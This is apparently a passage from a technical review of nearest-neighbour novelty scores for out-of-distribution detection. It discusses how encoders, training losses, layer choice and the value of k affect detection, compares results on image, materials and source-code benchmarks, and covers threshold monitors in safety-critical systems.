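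Taking the most extreme rank across metrics preserves an anomaly that shows up under only one of them, but it requires stricter thresholds. If five metrics gave independent scores and each flagged 5% of familiar inputs, together they would flag about 23%. To bring the total back to 5%, each could flag only about 1%. Real metrics are correlated, so the thresholds need less adjustment, but each extra metric also adds less information. With normalized vectors, the L2 and cosine distances to the k-th neighbour give identical ranks, so including both counts the same evidence twice.

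## Experiments that vary the encoder

The distance between two inputs depends on the encoder as well as the formula. If f is the encoder, the Euclidean distance between inputs x and y is ‖f(x) − f(y)‖, so retraining the network changes the distances even if the formula stays the same. In the simplest case, the encoder multiplies its input by a matrix A, and

‖Ax − Ay‖ = √((x − y)ᵀ AᵀA (x − y))

This is a Mahalanobis distance with AᵀA in place of Σ⁻¹, so training this encoder amounts to choosing a metric on the inputs. A deep network also defines a metric, but it stretches and shrinks distances by amounts that vary across the input space.

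Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps a novel input and a familiar one to the same vector. The two inputs are then equally far from every reference vector under any metric, so they get the same neighbour score for every k. In the linear example, this happens to any two inputs that differ only along a direction that A maps to zero. If the encoder preserves a small difference between the inputs, a metric such as whitening may still magnify it.

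In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a tendency of classifiers late in training. The vectors of familiar data shrink towards their class means, and the class means spread as far apart as possible. Measured from the overall mean, any two of C class means then have a cosine of −1/(C − 1), which is −0.11 for ten classes. Kim and Yoon note that complete collapse requires training long after the network stops making errors on its training data, but that the pattern begins to appear earlier.

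If neural collapse were complete on CIFAR-10, the 50,000 reference vectors would occupy ten points, with 5,000 at each. Every k from 1 to 5,000 would give the same score, the distance to the nearest class mean. Detection would then depend on where the encoder put new inputs. The encoder could map novel inputs far from all ten points, or exactly onto one of them, which would be feature collapse.

### Training loss and training length

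Sun and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with networks trained using a contrastive loss. With contrastive training, the neighbour score's average FPR95 fell from 29.15% to 11.07% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.68% to 38.47% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the score improved on all five OOD datasets. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 59.77% to 30.18% for photographs of plants but rose from 10.90% to 15.55% for textures.

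On CIFAR-10, the networks differed in training length as well as in loss. The contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 100. The contrastive network also classified more accurately, at 95.07% versus 94.21% on CIFAR-10 and 79.10% versus 75.08% on ImageNet. Some of the improvement in detection may therefore come from longer training or a generally better network.

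*GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) compared training methods on CIFAR-10, using OOD images that resemble the CIFAR-10 images. The neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.906 with ordinary training and between 0.889 and 0.917 with nine alternatives. The best alternative, CIDER, which uses a contrastive loss, improved on ordinary training by only about 0.01.

Training can also change which score works best. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about real OOD images. In Abrahao's experiments, it raised the AUROC of the network's confidence from 0.880 to 0.949 but lowered the neighbour score's from 0.906 to 0.889.

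Abrahao also trained ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-100 for different lengths of time. The neighbour score's AUROC rose from 0.803 after 100 passes to 0.813 after 400, which Abrahao attributes to progress towards neural collapse. But another table in the paper gives 0.778 for an ordinary network after 100 passes. The two 100-pass figures differ by more than the reported gain, so the gain is weak evidence that neural collapse helps.

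Bahri and colleagues tested label smoothing on 31 pairs of datasets. It raised AUROC on 26 pairs and lowered it on five. For a network trained to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, smoothing raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.441 to 0.520, where 0.5 is chance. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUROC for detecting handwritten characters from 0.980 to 0.960.

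### The choice of layer

Using a different layer changes the encoder without retraining the network. Bahri and colleagues computed the neighbour score at single layers of the CelebA network, trained without label smoothing. The table shows AUROC.

| OOD data | Output layer | One layer earlier | Two layers earlier | Three layers earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.472 | 0.722 | 0.638 | 0.583 |
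| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.586 | 0.959 | 0.964 | 0.993 |

The output layer does worst on both datasets, probably because it keeps little information except whether the person is smiling. The layer just before the output is best for CIFAR-100, while the earliest layer tested is best for handwritten characters. Label smoothing raised the output layer's AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 0.565, a smaller improvement than moving back one layer.

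Contrastive training applies its loss to a projection head, a small extra layer with 128 outputs. Sun and colleagues also found that, on ImageNet, the neighbour score worked better on the 2,048-entry vectors before this head than on its outputs, for all four OOD datasets. They suggest that the larger layer keeps more information.

An engineer can combine layers instead of choosing one. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, adding an early layer to the last one raised AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.899 to 0.916 but made almost no difference for unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes. The detector was based mainly on Mahalanobis distance, so a neighbour score might not benefit as much.

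### Training that makes detection worse

*Don't Collapse Your Features* is mainly about CenterLoss, which penalizes the distance between each training vector and its class centre. Adding CenterLoss raised classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. According to the paper, AUROC fell because overly tight classes leave less room for OOD inputs between them and distort the covariance that Mahalanobis distance uses.

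The evidence for this effect is limited. The comparison uses one random seed, and the difference of 0.012 is about half the range across five seeds for the version with CenterLoss, whose average AUROC varied from 0.921 to 0.945. The detector also feeds a Mahalanobis distance, a cosine similarity and the classifier's uncertainty into a small network trained partly on house numbers, so the experiment does not measure how CenterLoss affects a neighbour score.

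*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that neural collapse causes a different problem, the failure to detect images with simple geometric structure, by compressing too much of the variation into the directions that separate the classes. Vector length may be another cause. In Müller and Hein's tests on noise and plain colours, normalization alone removed every failure of the Mahalanobis detector.

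A much larger failure occurred in Abrahao's reimplementation of a rival method, PFS, which trains on outlier images and pushes their vectors into the null space of the final layer, the directions that don't affect the class scores. The classifier's confidence then separated OOD images from familiar ones well, with an AUROC of 0.938 on CIFAR-10. The neighbour score's AUROC was 0.144 on the same network and 0.198 on CIFAR-100, so it usually ranked familiar images as more novel than OOD ones.

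Abrahao offers a theorem to explain this. Suppose all familiar vectors lie in the subspace that the final layer uses and all OOD vectors lie in its null space. Every familiar vector is then at right angles to every OOD vector. If the familiar vectors have length r_ID and the OOD vectors have length r_OOD, Pythagoras' theorem gives

distance = √(r_ID² + r_OOD²)

for every pair. An OOD input is then equally far from all reference vectors, whatever their class, and k makes no difference to its score.

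Detection can still work when an OOD input is equally far from every reference vector. If all vectors have length 1, that distance is 1.41, which makes the input easy to distinguish from familiar inputs whose neighbours are 0.3 away. Abrahao acknowledges that failure also depends on how tightly each familiar class clusters.

On CIFAR-10, the reported average length was 4.51 for familiar vectors and 3.55 for OOD vectors. If the theorem's conditions held, OOD inputs would be about 5.74 from the reference set. A familiar vector of average length could score higher than that only if its k-th neighbour pointed more than 79° away from it, which is unlikely in a working classifier. The conditions did not hold exactly, since 39% of the squared length of familiar vectors lay outside the final layer's subspace, so some OOD vectors may have been much closer to the reference set than the theorem predicts.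 The experiment shows that training can reverse a neighbour score, but the theorem does not explain the reversal.

### Training on a single domain

Training on images from a single domain tends to suppress the appearance they share, as in the class subspace theorem. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that an idealized learner that keeps only what it needs for classification discards all information about the domain, assuming that the features identifying the domain are independent of those identifying the class. They acknowledge that real networks may not compress their inputs this far and that their experiments do not measure the lost information directly.

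They compared neighbour scores on four encoders, averaging the results over ten datasets that included tissue slides, satellite images and playing cards. One encoder was DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images without class labels, which they used both frozen and after fine-tuning (further training on the familiar data). FPR95 here is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold detects 95% of OOD images.

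| Encoder | FPR95, new classes from the same domain | FPR95, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained and fine-tuned | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training from scratch | 61.5% | 32.9% |

The two versions of DINOv2 give the clearest comparison because they share an architecture and starting weights. Fine-tuning improved the detection of new classes but made it much harder to detect images from other domains. With colon tissue as the familiar data, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 26.7% on handwritten digits, compared with 0.0% for frozen DINOv2. So the better encoder depends on which kind of OOD input the system will receive.

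Using both encoders avoids much of this trade-off. Yang and colleagues first flagged images that were far from the familiar data in frozen DINOv2, then applied a second neighbour score to the rest using the fine-tuned ResNet-50. FPR95 averaged 2.5% on other domains and 64.3% on new classes. These averages exclude a dataset of rocks, where unusual training images, including a photograph of a marble countertop, raised the first threshold so much that FPR95 on other domains was 52.5%. Setting that threshold to accept 98% of the training images instead of 99% lowered this FPR95 to 27.9%.

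Another option is to preserve the information during training. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to classify images and also to predict the part of DINOv2's vector that does not separate the classes. This lowered the neighbour score's FPR95 from 35.0% to 22.7% on other domains and from 70.3% to 68.4% on new classes. The deployed system needs only the ResNet-50.

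### Whether compact classes help or hurt

Contrastive training and label smoothing usually improve detection while making classes more compact, yet the papers on collapse warn against compactness. These findings can both hold if detection depends on how far novel inputs move relative to familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs start at a distance of 0.5 from their neighbours and novel inputs at 1.0. If training reduces these distances to 0.2 and 0.8, detection becomes easier. If it reduces them to 0.2 and 0.15, novel inputs get lower novelty scores than familiar ones, even though the familiar classes are just as compact as in the first case.

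Bahri and colleagues' contraction argument relies on the same condition, which they checked on two pairs of datasets by plotting nearest-neighbour distances. Label smoothing brought both familiar and novel inputs closer to the training data, but moved the familiar ones more. AUROC rose on both pairs, from 0.962 to 0.989 and from 0.857 to 0.906.

In the single-domain experiments, the contrastive network was better than the fine-tuned ResNet-50 at detecting new classes but worse at detecting other domains. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, contrastive training likewise lowered FPR95 from 70.3% to 64.7% on new classes but raised it from 35.0% to 44.4% on other domains. Each network's familiar classes are equally compact in both tests, so compactness alone cannot explain the opposite results. The contrastive loss might not be the cause, however, because at least in the 2025 study the ordinary network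 had the advantage of ImageNet pretraining.

The amount of collapse also does not predict performance across datasets. The 2026 paper measures collapse by dividing the effective rank of the representations by the number of classes, so a value near 1 means severe collapse. The ratio was about 62 for rocks and close to 1 for colon tissue and food. In the 2025 experiments, the neighbour score's FPR95 on other domains was 61.8% for rocks, 13.2% for colon tissue and 62.7% for food. Rocks therefore had the least collapse but almost the worst detection. Other differences may matter more, since the rock dataset had only about 1,550 training images and the other two had more than 67,000 each.

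An engineer can check for harmful contraction by saving the network at several points in training and measuring neighbour distances at each point for held-out familiar inputs and several kinds of OOD input. The OOD inputs are necessary because the check compares how fast the two sets of distances shrink. If the distances for one kind of OOD input shrink faster than those for familiar inputs, further training is making that kind harder to detect, even if classification accuracy is still rising.

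### Distance-preserving training

Another approach is to limit how much the encoder can shrink distances. An encoder f is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants a and b such that

a‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ b‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in its vector.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. Their method, SNGP, applies spectral normalization, which scales down a layer's weights if the layer could stretch distances beyond a chosen limit. This gives only an upper bound, since a network that maps every input to zero also satisfies it. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output g(x). If g multiplies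 distances by at most α, with α below 1, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − α)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖x + g(x) − y − g(y)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − y‖

For L blocks in a row, the constants become (1 − α)^L and (1 + α)^L.

The guarantee is weak for a deep network. With eight blocks and α = 0.5, the encoder may shrink some distances to as little as 0.4% of their original size and stretch others by a factor of up to 25.6. The same limits apply to the distance to the k-th neighbour. A novel input is therefore certain to score higher than a familiar one only if its distance to its k-th neighbour, measured between raw inputs, is more than 3^8, or 6,561, times the familiar input's.

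A distance-preserving encoder also has to keep some of the large pixel differences caused by a slight sideways shift, which are irrelevant to novelty. Normalizing the final vectors weakens the guarantee further, because two vectors that differ only in length become identical.

The lower bound cannot hold for all possible images if the encoder reduces the number of dimensions. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from a sphere with an m-dimensional surface into m-dimensional space sends some pair of opposite points to the same vector. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions and ResNet-18's representation has 512, so if pixel values can vary continuously, the encoder must map some pairs of different images to the same vector. The calculation for residual blocks avoids this only by assuming that each block preserves the number of dimensions, which is not true of every layer in a standard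 ResNet. The bound could still hold on real photographs if they vary in few enough directions.

SNGP also replaces the classifier's output layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. Its results therefore do not show how much spectral normalization alone would improve a neighbour score. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) tested several methods that estimate uncertainty from a single pass through a network, including distance-preserving ones. The methods detected OOD data well, but their uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated when the inputs changed gradually. For example, such a network might reliably flag house numbers as unfamiliar but underestimate its error rate on increasingly blurred photographs.

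## Benchmark comparisons across fields

The experiments so far mostly varied one choice on a handful of encoders, whereas a benchmark runs many detectors on a shared collection of networks and datasets. It can show whether a result from one encoder holds for others, and whether a different kind of detector still outperforms the neighbour score at its best setting. It is less useful for explaining a result, because the detectors usually differ in formula, normalization and tuning at once. The choice of OOD datasets can also be enough to determine which detector performs best.

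### Near and far OOD images

Image benchmarks divide OOD data into near-OOD images, which resemble the training images but show other classes, and far-OOD images, which differ visibly in content or style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the OpenOOD benchmark counts CIFAR-100 as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers and textures as far. These labels describe how the images look to people, so an encoder can still place far-OOD images close to training images, as Bahri and colleagues' network did with house numbers.

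*RankOOD* (2025) includes OpenOOD results, with the spread between runs, for networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table compares the FPR95 of the neighbour score with that of the simplest alternative, the classifier's probability for its top class.

| OOD data | Group | Neighbour score | Top-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (similar unfamiliar classes) | Near | 73.7% ± 0.3 | 66.0% ± 0.1 |
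| NINCO (unfamiliar classes) | Near | 46.6% ± 0.7 | 43.7% ± 0.8 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 24.5% ± 1.1 | 26.5% ± 0.7 |
| Textures | Far | 24.5% ± 0.3 | 44.6% ± 0.7 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | Far | 32.9% ± 1.1 | 35.2% ± 0.2 |

The neighbour score is worse on both near-OOD sets, by an average of 5.4 points, and better on all three far-OOD sets, by an average of 8.2 points. Both gaps are about ten times the spread of the neighbour score's averages, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain them. Most of the far-OOD advantage comes from Textures. Averaged over all five sets, the neighbour score is 2.8 points better, but without Textures it is 1.6 points worse.

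*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) compared 12 detectors on OpenOOD's image sets, including the paper's own method, which estimates how much a new input would add to the diversity of each familiar class. The table shows where the nearest-neighbour score ranked.

| Familiar data | AUROC | Rank by AUROC | FPR95 | Rank by FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
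| CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 4th | 27.5% | 2nd |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.817 | 2nd | 56.2% | 9th |
| ImageNet | 0.791 | 9th | 53.3% | 7th |

On CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour score ranks second by AUROC and ninth by FPR95. The AUROC rank means little, because only 0.001 separates second place from fifth. Its FPR95, however, is four points higher than the best detector's, and CIFAR-10, one of the two near-OOD sets, contributes the most to that gap. The score's FPR95 was 72.8% on CIFAR-10, the second-worst of the 12 detectors, and 48.6% on handwritten digits, the second-best. Pasarkar and Dieng averaged the CIFAR results over three trained networks but did not report the spread.

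On ImageNet, the neighbour score had the highest AUROC of any method on Textures (0.937) and the second-lowest on SSB-Hard (0.575). Both figures are averages over three networks. The neighbour results for two very different networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, are identical to the last digit on all five datasets and both measures, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other. If the miscopied network's correct AUROC on Textures is below 0.911, the neighbour score falls to second place there, behind Pasarkar and Dieng's method.

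### Materials

*MOOD* tests whether detectors developed for images also work on graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms joined by links. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng trained four kinds of network to predict five material properties, including refractive index and stiffness. They split the materials by 15 rules, such as whether a material contains oxygen, and treated the larger group as ID and the smaller as OOD. Dropping the smallest groups left 264 combinations of property, network and rule, and they trained the network three times for nearly all of them.

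None of the 15 detectors had a mean AUROC above 0.531. The table shows the neighbour-based scores, vector length, and a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD vectors, which a deployed system would not have.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Share of combinations above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour | 0.531 | 13.5% |
| Local outlier factor, k = 20 | 0.526 | 13.1% |
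| Mean distance to 20 neighbours | 0.512 | 10.4% |
| Mean distance to 50 neighbours | 0.508 | 9.3% |
| Vector length | 0.500 | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier with OOD labels | 0.543 | 16.4% |

The first row is the ordinary neighbour score with k = 1. The two mean-distance scores use normalized vectors, for which cosine and Euclidean distance give the same order at k = 1, so the rows compare values of k rather than distance metrics. AUROC falls from 0.531 to 0.508 as k rises from 1 to 50. These averages vary by only about 0.001 between training runs, so the decline is repeatable, but even the best value is too close to chance (0.5) to be useful. With one network, ALIGNN, the mean falls from 0.530 at k = 1 to 0.502 at k = 20 and 0.497 at k = 50, which is slightly below chance.

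The labelled classifier helps show whether poor detection comes from the encoder or the detector. For refractive index and shear modulus (resistance to a change of shape), its mean AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.57 and 0.56 for the nearest-neighbour score. The representations therefore contain some information that the neighbour score misses. For the other three properties, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.50, and a small neural network did no better. Changing k or the metric is unlikely to help there, because even classifiers trained on OOD examples perform no better than chance.

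Poor detection may not matter for some of these groups. For bulk modulus (resistance to compression), ALIGNN's average error was 0.060 on ID materials and 0.061 on OOD materials, so a detector that flagged the OOD group would have rejected predictions nearly as accurate as those for the ID group. Yu and colleagues also found that highly symmetric crystals, one of their OOD groups, lie near the centre of the training data. They warn that dividing materials by a rule does not automatically produce OOD data.

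Detection was somewhat better in the combinations where it mattered, the 153 of 264 in which the network made larger errors on the OOD group. The nearest-neighbour score's mean AUROC on these was 0.549, and a fitted line shows AUROC rising by about 0.18 each time the ratio of OOD error to ID error doubles. The neighbour distance can also help decide which predictions to withhold. In one set of training runs, withholding the predictions with the largest mean distance to ten neighbours achieved 36% of the improvement over random selection that perfect knowledge of the errors would give.

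### Source code

The effect of k was much larger in a study of language-model representations. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens used CodeBERT, a small language model trained on program code and English. Their data were 8,065 pairs of code excerpts, each pair made up of a security flaw and its repaired version. They tested three kinds of OOD data: new repair patterns, projects absent from training, and flaws disclosed in 2024. The table shows AUROC for the average cosine distance to k neighbours.

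| k | New project | New repair pattern | Disclosed in 2024 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.720 | 0.794 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 0.776 | 0.693 | 0.740 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.659 | 0.709 | 0.676 |
| 30 | 0.713 | 0.609 | 0.651 | 0.631 |
| 100 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.589 | 0.598 |

Each figure is the best from dozens of combinations of encoder variant, layer and transformation. Ievtushenko and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing among them, so the figures are probably too high. This selection affects every row, however, so it is unlikely to explain the 0.141 decline in the mean. New projects are the exception, with the best result at k = 3. That may be chance, since the test set has only about 150 pairs from new projects, so the sampling error of the AUROC is roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

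Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that code is familiar if it matches even one pattern in the training data, which would explain why more distant neighbours mostly add noise. This also makes k/n less useful as a guide to choosing k. Sun and colleagues used k/n = 0.1% for CIFAR-10, which corresponds to k of at most 14 here, but the mean AUROC is already 0.063 lower at k = 10 than at k = 1.

The study also found that whitening raised the best mean AUROC of neighbour search from 0.710 to 0.739, and the average over all layers and encoder variants from 0.576 to 0.613. The increase in the average is stronger evidence because it does not depend on picking the best combination. A Mahalanobis detector reached only 0.547, but it ignored correlations between entries of the vector, so this result is weak evidence about the full Mahalanobis method.

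Fine-tuning CodeBERT to find flaws made almost no difference to the best mean AUROC, which was 0.735 with fine-tuning and 0.739 without it. Each model was trained only once, so this gap is too small to support the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning harms detection. The choice of layer had a larger effect, with a best mean AUROC of 0.739 at layer 3 and 0.708 at the last layer. At layer 0 it was exactly 0.500, probably because the vectors come from a marker at the start of the input. This marker would have the same vector for every input until the network mixes in the surrounding code, so all distances at layer 0 would be equal.

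Distance predicted the classifier's errors only weakly. The fine-tuned CodeBERT correctly classified 83.4% of the tenth of the test set closest to the training data and 47.9% of the farthest tenth. But the probability that a random error lay farther from the training data than a random correct answer was only 0.593. For the errors of Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model more than 50 times as large, the same probability was 0.556 using CodeBERT's distances. The average distances of whole groups did not match their error rates either. Flaws from 2024 lay farthest from the training data, yet CodeBERT's accuracy was 57.4% on them and 51.7% on new projects. With these sample sizes, the difference in accuracy could be chance, but there is no evidence here that the more distant group was harder.

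### Comparison with the local outlier factor

In *MOOD*, the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, did better than the mean distance when both used k = 20, but worse than the neighbour score at k = 1. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the k used for the neighbour score.

An older comparison by Gu and colleagues found much larger differences on six numerical datasets. They used no encoder, and their reference data included anomalies. The last column shows an adjusted neighbour distance, calculated by comparing each record's root-mean-square distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' root-mean-square distances to their own neighbours.

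| Dataset | Features | Mean distance | LOF | Adjusted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gisette | 4,970 | 0.570 | 0.675 | 0.705 |
| isolet | 617 | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.765 |
| letter | 617 | 0.716 | 0.785 | 0.810 |
| madelon | 500 | 0.561 | 0.545 | 0.555 |
| cancer | 30 | 0.978 | 0.810 | 0.694 |
| ionosphere | 33 | 0.983 | 0.945 | 0.937 |

LOF does better on the first three datasets and worse on the other three, with by far the largest loss on cancer. The adjusted distance follows the same pattern. Without the adjustment, the root-mean-square distance had an AUROC of 0.569 on gisette and 0.977 on cancer. This suggests that the comparison with neighbours causes both LOF's gains and its losses.

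Gu and colleagues link the pattern to dimension because LOF does best on the datasets with the most features, but six datasets are too few to tell whether dimension or the arrangement of the anomalies is responsible. In one of their simulated examples, the anomalies form a small cluster far from everything else, and LOF classifies some of them as normal because each has other anomalies nearby at a similar density. This could also explain some of LOF's worst results on their 23 other datasets. On three of these datasets, LOF had an AUROC below 0.43 while the mean distance had one above 0.93. A clean reference set avoids this problem because it contains no anomalies.

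### How comparisons produce false winners

Which method performs best can depend on which out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets a researcher reports. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared neighbour scores from an ordinary network and from a Bayesian one, which averages over many plausible sets of weights. They trained both networks on 500 handwritten digits and measured distances between vectors of class scores.

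| OOD data | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.771 | 0.807 |
| Japanese characters | 0.771 | 0.831 |
| Handwritten alphabets | 0.991 | 0.883 |
| Printed letters | 0.904 | 0.861 |

Raina and Schmah report results on all four sets. The Bayesian version does better on the first two and the ordinary version does better on the last two, so which version looks better depends on which sets are reported.

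Trying many settings and keeping the best also favours lucky results. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and each measured FPR95 has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, about the spread of the neighbour score's far-OOD average in *RankOOD*. The best of the ten will look about 1.2 points better than it is. If a researcher tunes a new method this way and leaves the competing methods at their default settings, the new method gains that advantage even if it detects nothing more.

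Tuning on separate OOD data keeps the test data out of the choice of settings, but the separate data may be too easy to show which settings are best. Pasarkar and Dieng chose k, and the settings of most other methods, on images of random noise. Noise is usually easy to tell from photographs, and if every k separates the two perfectly, the validation data cannot show which k is best for unfamiliar objects. They also chose among 32 combinations of settings for their own method, but left one rival at its default settings because tuning it would have taken too much computation.

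*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* takes its comparison figures from the original papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard, and leaves gaps where none is available. Reusing published results saves a great deal of computation but makes comparisons less uniform, since the methods may have had different amounts of tuning.

Counting wins is unreliable when all the scores are near chance. In *MOOD*, vector length had a mean AUROC of 0.500 but ranked first in about 23 of the 264 combinations, compared with 13 for the mean distance to 20 neighbours. The smallest task averaged only 98 test materials per group. At that size, an uninformative score exceeds an AUROC of 0.55 about one time in nine.

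A fair protocol would fix the following before anyone sees the OOD test results:

1. The encoders, the layer and the reference set, with several training runs for each encoder.
2. The exact formula, including normalization and whether the score is a mean or a k-th distance.
3. The values of k and the metrics to try, with a similar tuning effort for every competing method.
4. The validation data for choosing among them, from different sources than the test data.
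5. The near-OOD and far-OOD test sets, with a commitment to report each one separately.
6. The performance measure, including which class counts as positive.

Every detector should also run on the same trained networks, so that researchers can compare results network by network. Suppose one score has an FPR95 of 30%, 33% and 36% on three networks, and another has 31%, 34% and 37%. The first is better by one point on every network, but this difference would look like noise if researchers compared only the averages and the variation across networks. Yu and colleagues have published the vectors from all their networks, and testing a new detector on the whole collection takes less than an hour on one processor. Anyone can therefore run a full sweep over k and the metric on identical representations without training any networks.

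## Using the scores in safety-critical systems

A deployed detector needs a runtime monitor, which compares each novelty score with the threshold and triggers an action when the score exceeds it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes two possible responses: asking a human operator to intervene, or switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance. For example, a car might slow down, or a diagnostic program might withhold its diagnosis. False alarms can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes for an ordinary scene may cause a collision.

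A neighbour score has a practical advantage if a person takes over, because the system can show them the closest familiar inputs. In STOOD-X, Sevillano and colleagues display these examples along with the features they share with the new input. The user decides whether the model should process the new input anyway.

People may also accept a model's output without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, point out that this can happen with medical models because they perform well on most cases. An alarm can counter this bias only if people take it seriously, which is unlikely if nearly every alarm is false.

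### The share of alarms that are real

On ImageNet, the neighbour score of Sun and colleagues had an FPR95 of 38.5%, so it detected 61.5% of novel images at a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose a monitor with these rates receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are novel. It flags 615 of the novel inputs and misses 385. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 familiar inputs, or 49,950. Of the 50,565 alarms, 615 are real, or about 1.2%.

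Detecting every novel input would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.06%. But a stricter threshold also misses more novel inputs, and how many more it misses depends on the score. The table uses the two simulated scores from Hennhöfer and Preisach, both with an AUROC of 0.9, and again assumes one novel input in 1,000.

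| False alarm rate | Real alarms, first score | Real alarms, second score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 32% |

With the first score, a stricter threshold barely helps, because a novel input is at most nine times as likely as a familiar one to trigger an alarm. At any threshold, no more than 0.9% of alarms come from novel inputs.

Conformal calibration at a rate as low as 0.06% needs more than 1,600 calibration inputs. With only about that many, the threshold depends entirely on the highest calibration score.

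At a 5% false alarm rate, a camera that supplies ten frames a second produces 1,800 false alarms an hour, although they would tend to come in bursts because consecutive frames are similar. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, address this by calibrating on whole robot runs instead of single moments, using a threshold that changes over the course of a run. If the runs are exchangeable, the probability that a successful run triggers any false alarm is at most the chosen rate.

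### Missed inputs at the same false alarm rate

Changing the metric or k after deployment could make the system miss many more novel inputs without visibly changing the number of alarms. The table takes the FPR95 figures from Kim and Yoon's comparison of distances to class means and applies them to the same million inputs.

| Distance to nearest class mean | Novel inputs missed, out of 1,000 | Total alarms |
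|---|---|---|
| L1 | 524 | 50,426 |
| L2 | 493 | 50,457 |
| Mahalanobis | 474 | 50,476 |
| Mahalanobis, without normalization | 629 | 50,321 |

Leaving out normalization causes the detector to miss 155 more novel inputs but changes the total number of alarms by only 0.3%. Even with independent inputs, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 220 between batches of one million inputs, so an operator could not notice the difference from the alarm count. To measure the extra misses, the engineer has to run both versions on inputs known to be novel.

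Published comparisons of different values of k mostly report AUROC, which does not determine the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate. That rate can be roughly estimated from AUROC by assuming that ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with equal spread. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, the mean AUROC fell from 0.739 at k = 1 to 0.598 at k = 100. Under this assumption, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would miss about 77% of novel inputs at k = 1 and about 90% at k = 100.

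### Novelty and error

A monitor for a safety-critical system should prevent harm from wrong outputs, and novelty is only an indirect sign of error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how far novelty and error differ. They paired three ID image datasets with 27 sets of OOD images and used two networks for each pair. They simulated a perfect novelty detector that flags every OOD image and accepts every ID image. When the OOD images showed unfamiliar classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on ID images.

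The share of a network's errors that a novelty detector misses depends heavily on how common novel inputs are. Suppose a network is 92% accurate on familiar images and wrong on every novel one. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 800 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on novel ones, so a perfect novelty detector catches 93% of its errors. If only 1,000 of a million images are novel, the network makes 79,920 errors on familiar images, and the same detector catches 1.2% of all errors. A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and novel images can therefore make novelty detection look far more protective than it would be in use.

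A network can also classify novel inputs correctly. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images to one level, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that flagged all of these images would reject about four correct answers for every error.

An input can still be worth flagging even if the model might handle it correctly. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe, but point out that a safety argument assumes a particular range of operating conditions. Outside that range, the evidence for the model's safety no longer applies, even if the model's answer is right. A novelty alarm is therefore easier to defend as a warning that this evidence is missing than as a prediction of error.

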